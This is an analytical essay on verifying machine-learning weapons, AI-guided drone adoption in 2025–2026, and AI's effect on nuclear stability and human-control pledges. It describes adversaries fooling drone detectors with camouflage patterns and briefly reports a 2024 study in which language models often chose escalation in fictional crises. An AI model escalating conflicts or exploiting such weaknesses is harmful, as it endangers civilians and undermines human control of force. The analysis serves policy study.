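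It is also hard to say which conditions count as "like those tested", because the limits of a learned model's design space are not clearly known. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrated this with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from the parabola *y* = *x*². The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but drifts away from it in a wide gap between two points. It still returns a value for every *x* in the gap, and nothing marks those values as guesses. The gap is easy to see on a graph, but an image consists of many thousands of numbers, so nobody can plot the gaps between the images in a training set.

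A learned model can fail in conditions that everyone thought it could handle. Its developers may say in good faith that it works in winter, even though their pictures include no vehicle under fresh snow in low sunlight. Conditions can also change after training. Stadelmann and colleagues imagined a site that civilians now use to distribute supplies. The software ranks it high as a target because it closely resembles places of past hostile activity.

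They also showed how small error rates accumulate. In an industrial inspection task, a model that is right about 95% of single images may have to examine 30 images of one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A drone's camera takes about 30 images a second, and averaging over them removes much of the random error, as Scaleout found with its position estimates. Averaging doesn't help when the error is systematic. For example, a farm trailer that resembles a missile launcher in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

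A confidence score cannot replace a known failure rate. Pixel Magazine (2026), in *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque*, describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen shows a military vehicle's type and an identification probability of 89%, and the weapon then fires automatically. If the score is well calibrated, about 11 in every 100 identifications at that level are wrong. The score doesn't indicate whether the errors confuse one military vehicle with another or a military vehicle with a bus, which matters far more. Calibration, like accuracy, can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Developers can compare the outputs of several models to detect unfamiliar inputs, but Stadelmann and colleagues cautioned that such methods often need much more computing and expertise and still leave some confident errors.

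Simulation can make it practical to run more trials. After a test with eight drones in Britain in April 2026, a representative of the developer Applied Intuition UK told Janes that engineers can run thousands of iterations in simulation, faster than real time. Three thousand trials may take days instead of years. The company said that this removes lower-level faults, which is a sensible use of simulation. But a mistake in the simulator recurs in every run, so testers cannot count the runs as independent evidence about the real world until they have checked the simulator against live trials.

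### Predictable to the commander but not to the enemy

Hagström wrote that a weapon's effects must be predictable to the commanding officer, but its behaviour should be unpredictable to the opponent. Another contributor to the volume by Boulanin and colleagues described this as at least a partial conflict of goals, which policymakers have to resolve through clear doctrine and defined uses.

The conflict is limited because the commander and the enemy want to predict different things. The commander needs to know what the weapon might hit, and where and when, while the enemy wants to know its route and what would disrupt it. A missile that varies its route at random on the way to a fixed radar station can satisfy the commander and still surprise the enemy. Doing both is harder when the weapon also selects the target, because the enemy can imitate or hide the features that trigger an attack.

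An enemy may come to know more than the user about how a learned model behaves. Svenmarck and colleagues noted that attackers can deceive a neural network by manipulating its input in ways people cannot perceive, even without knowing which model it uses. A carefully designed camouflage pattern on the ground could deceive a drone's detector. An opponent who has captured a few drones can try out patterns until one works reliably, and can then predict what the weapon will do in a situation its user has never tested. Hagström noted that the same complexity makes it hard to prove both that a system is predictable and that it has no weakness for an enemy to exploit.

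Random trials only measure how often a weapon fails when conditions arise by chance. An enemy who discovers the one condition in 10,000 that causes a failure will create it on purpose, and the failure rate in battle may then be far higher than 1 in 10,000. Testers can usefully hire people to attack the model in the same way, but whether they find a weakness depends as much on their skill and time as on the weapon.

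### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Hagström expected machine learning to come into use "where such methods are applicable". But because weapons have different requirements from the applications where it had succeeded, he thought it was not "obvious that they will be applied in a wide range of military systems". In his closing paragraph he added that it was "not obvious that the methods will be useful" in applications as safety-critical as weapons.

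They have adopted them quickly. DroneLife (2025) reported that Auterion, a maker of drone software, was shipping more than 33,000 of its Skynode control units to Ukraine in September 2025. It elsewhere describes them as AI-driven strike kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, which comes to about $1,500 each. The 33,000 figure is the company's own and counts deliveries, not attacks. Ukrainian forces already use onboard AI in cheap loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

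They also deploy small swarms in which onboard software determines which drone attacks first and when, as described in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Engineers can program such coordination with ordinary rules, so the swarms are weaker evidence that machine learning is spreading than the recognition software.

Militaries had begun using machine learning for surveillance and decision support before Hagström wrote. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with software, and later expanded it into a system that helps staff find and prioritise targets. He thought machine learning was suitable for such uses, so Maven's growth is unsurprising given his view.

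The Swedish trial went further by combining learned recognition with an attack. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive charge. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) adds that people defined the mission and its limits and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot did not intervene. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also depended on a map that people had drawn. These limits resemble the pre-use control that Hagström recommended.

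The trial provides little evidence of reliability. InternetUA names the drone as BAE Systems' ALMA and says that the data link stayed up throughout. Scaleout, describing its Arctic tests, names a different airframe, the Airolit S1, and stresses that the drone can work without a connection. BAE did not mention the strike in its own press release on the event. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog challenged its detection models, and that a model will perform worse against camouflage or new types of target unless it is updated, but it gives no count of missed or false detections.

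Saab is aiming for possible operational deployment of its fighter agents within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. If that happens, machine learning will have spread from cheap drones to some of the most expensive and carefully tested machines an air force owns.

Hagström's doubt about wide adoption now looks wrong, but his rule about where the methods work has held up fairly well. He seems to have misjudged how much verification armed forces would insist on. He had in mind conservative developers who test a weapon thoroughly before anyone fields it. A country under invasion may reasonably prefer a drone that sometimes picks the wrong vehicle to one that loses its radio link to jamming and hits nothing. This is a serious argument against holding a $1,500 kit to the verification standards used for aircraft. The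 argument is much weaker where civilians are nearby, because a wrong identification could harm them and they never agreed to that risk.

None of this solved the verification problem, and rapid retraining, one remedy for scarce data, makes it worse. 24 Канал reports that Scaleout can adapt a model from desert to city within a day with new sensor data. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, regards such speed as a lasting advantage. Retraining narrows the gap between training and the battlefield, but each update also produces a model with a somewhat different design space, and the 3,000 trials of the old version do not establish that the new one is reliable. In Scaleout's design, units train the models on the ground, and the platform can send updates to whole swarms "without manual intervention", so an error in one update could appear in every drone at once.

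Developers can reduce this risk by running each new version on a library of recorded flights before release. Computers can run these tests overnight, and the tests will catch an update that has become worse at recognising something familiar, but not failures in conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

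## What the argument implies for nuclear risk and strategic stability

Hagström's 2019 chapter makes no argument about nuclear weapons. Its closest reference is one sentence on Aegis, an American missile defence system, which he mentions only as a larger system related to the Phalanx. The chapter provided part of the technical background for the volume by Boulanin and colleagues, and other contributors drew the strategic conclusions.

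### From unreliable software to a change of nuclear posture

Those conclusions depend on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Neither side gains by striking first while both have this capability.

In the concluding chapter, Boulanin cites Hagström on only one page, mainly for the point that learned models are opaque and that armed forces must solve hard testing problems before they can trust them. The executive summary, which names no contributors, goes further and calls AI systems "brittle", meaning that they may fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those they were trained in. That word comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich. Hagström wrote only that a system's behaviour is unpredictable outside its design space.

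The editor bases the rest of the argument on other people's views. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, thought that developers and governments might find the gains in performance irresistible. Sauer and Justin Bronk, a British air power specialist, feared that some states would lower their safety standards to stay ahead of rivals. Hagström's chapter doesn't support this claim, because he described weapon developers as conservative, but the rush to field AI-guided drones since then does support it.

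Nuclear forces have been much slower to change. Boulanin noted in 2019 that the US military still used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate its nuclear operations. Militaries are therefore more likely to adopt AI early in conventional weapons, and Horowitz and Sauer both thought the main nuclear danger would come from that use. Horowitz argued that a country has reason to fear a rapid defeat if its opponent can win a conventional war at machine speed. He added that the speed causes the instability, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect without AI.

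Rivals may also misjudge each other's software, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the program that searches for a submarine. Both the executive summary and Boulanin's conclusion make this point, and Boulanin credits the wider argument about perception to Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Rickli's example was a March 2018 speech in which Vladimir Putin said that nothing in the world could withstand Russia's new underwater drones, whose performance outsiders could only guess at.

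The executive summary describes a worrying scenario in which a state changes its nuclear doctrine solely because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. According to Horowitz, such a state might adopt launch on warning (firing before the incoming warheads land), authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons early in a conflict, or even strike first. The executive summary also mentions adopting new and untested technology, which would put more unverified software into service and give the rival another reason to worry.

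Boulanin concluded that AI had not yet transformed nuclear strategy. Sea Hunter, an American uncrewed ship that could track missile submarines, did not seem mature enough to threaten any country's second-strike capability.

Hagström's verification problem also gives an attacker a reason for restraint, though he did not draw this conclusion. Suppose that software can locate each of eight submarines at sea with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance of locating all eight is 0.95⁸, or 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker can't even be sure of the 95%, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. But the defender, who can't inspect the software, will probably plan for the case in which it works, and that fear can lead to a more dangerous posture even though the uncertainty ought to deter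 the attacker.

### Borrie's case for better warning

John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research gave the opposing view in the same volume. He wrote that faster and more reliable systems could in principle reduce the risk of nuclear use by helping people make better-informed decisions in a crisis.

The cold war false alarms that Borrie described give this some support, because better equipment could plausibly have prevented all three. In November 1979 someone loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and staff at an American warning centre saw what looked like a Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip led commanders to tell the president's national security adviser that 220 missiles were on their way, and then 2,200. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistook a reflection off clouds for the exhaust of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on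 duty, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five.

A more reliable warning system would make alarms more credible, but its reliability would be hard to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. It will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one, so an officer who doubts an alarm will nearly always be right. If engineers cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as not. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by observation alone, they would need about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm.

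Engineers can replay old sensor recordings, but these contain no nuclear attack and few real crises. This shortage is an extreme case of Hagström's data problem. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues, identifies it as a common concern about training AI for nuclear decisions.

Borrie himself cautioned that systems meant to give leaders a clearer picture might do the opposite, and he doubted that people used to dependable smartphones would share Petrov's scepticism. His argument is strongest for modest uses, such as software that compares radar with satellite data and flags a disagreement for a person to resolve, and weakest where the software's output replaces an independent check.

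### Unpredictable weapons and predictable states

Hagström wanted a weapon to be predictable to its commander and unpredictable to the opponent. Boulanin called this "paradoxical" in his introduction, but in the conclusion he quoted only the part about the commander. Being unpredictable to the opponent seems to conflict with nuclear stability, which depends partly on each side being able to foresee what the other will do. Hagström did not discuss this conflict, so what follows is an inference from his chapter.

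Missile submarines show that a state can hide a weapon's location and technical weaknesses while making clear when it would use the weapon. Only the crew should know where a submarine is, but everyone should know that it will retaliate if its country suffers a nuclear attack. Keeping the position secret makes the threat of retaliation more believable.

The Soviet Union brought Dead Hand, a system for guaranteed retaliation, into service in 1985. In Borrie's account, leaders could switch it on in a crisis and wait. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership was cut off, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. This may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire early. But they kept the system secret, so they could not expect it to make the Americans more careful.

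Machine learning adds a difficulty separate from secrecy, because commanders may be unable to predict how their own weapons will behave. If an uncrewed ship uses a learned model to follow a foreign missile submarine, its owner might sincerely promise that it will keep its distance, and be wrong. If the ship comes too close, the submarine's captain can't tell whether it is following an order or has made an error. The half of Hagström's requirement that Boulanin did quote therefore matters more for nuclear stability, because a government can't make reliable promises about a weapon that its own commanders can't predict.

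Rules of conduct could ease the conflict. Su and colleagues suggest building on the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. A navy can follow such rules without revealing its patrol routes, but its machines would have to comply too.

### What SIPRI kept and changed after 2019

In SIPRI's final report on the project, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) kept the argument about perception and most of the caution about timing. They expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly and steadily, and warned that a rival's investment in AI could alone cause alarm. They also gave more weight to which state adopts it. A dominant power's AI could weaken a smaller rival's deterrent, while a weaker state might use AI to restore the balance. They found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering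 nuclear use, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

Their survey of nuclear arsenals also shows how broadly the term "AI" is used. They listed the Babur-2 cruise missile's navigation, which compares the ground below with a stored map, among Pakistan's uses of AI. That technique dates from the Cold War, and Hagström could have used it as an example of familiar automation under a newer name.

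By June 2025 the emphasis had moved from nuclear systems to conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces and software that advises commanders. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by SIPRI's Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines both. Hagström had considered decision support a suitable use of machine learning. Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that people will stay involved, but argue that opaque advice and time pressure can deprive them of the conditions they need to exercise judgement. Software may predict a missile's impact point very well, because the flight follows physical laws, but it is much less dependable at judging whether an enemy intends to back down.

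They also cite a 2024 study of fictional crises in which language models often chose to escalate. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Their point that nobody could explain the models' choices holds up better.

Chernavskikh and Palayer are more specific than the 2019 volume about which states are at risk. They expect key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, while smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The risk also depends on a country's existing posture. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, whereas states that store warheads apart from their missiles have more time to discover a mistake.

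Since 2019, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radars. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the air and space attacks that could lead to nuclear use. This resembles the change of posture that the 2019 contributors feared, except that Russia was reacting to drones it could see and count, not misjudging hidden software. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which suggests that its threshold for nuclear use is higher than the doctrine's wording implies.

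During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan an incentive to automate more of its response. The danger came mainly from the missile's short flight time and the uncertainty about its warhead, both of which would have existed without AI. But a government with half a minute to decide will be tempted to use software that is supposed to produce an answer in one second, whether or not anyone has verified that the software works.

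### Who has promised human control

Chernavskikh and Palayer counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The positions that Su and colleagues recorded up to October 2025 were these:

| State | Position on human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty; all three also endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action on military AI |
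| China | Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly stressed human control in November 2024 |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action |
| Russia | No clear official position; the commander of its missile forces called replacing people "currently impractical" in December 2024 |
| India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

None of these is a treaty, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers had made no formal joint declaration by then. In May 2025 Russia and China called for multilateral engagement on military AI, but in the context of autonomous weapons. Some governments without nuclear weapons have objected to the principle because their officials worry that insisting on a human decision makes nuclear use look legitimate as long as a person orders it. The United States dropped the relevant sentence from its 2023 declaration on military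 AI while seeking wider support.

As Su and colleagues point out, states have also not specified which actions their promises require people to control. The 2022 joint paper covers actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include every program that filters satellite data or ranks threats, or only the final briefing to a president.

Hagström's account of control would not settle this. Soviet leaders who activated Dead Hand after careful thought would have met much the same standard as his Phalanx crew. Borrie feared that the officers in the bunker would then simply work through their checklist. Control before use is a poor model for an irreversible decision that could kill millions of people. The United States already applies two standards, requiring a human "in the loop" for nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment"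 for autonomous conventional weapons.

Su and colleagues recommend an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable first goal. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed platform that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise label a nuclear drone as conventional. They believe no state operates an autonomous nuclear weapon system yet, but Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A ban that exempted Poseidon would achieve little, and Russia is among the countries that have not taken a clear position.
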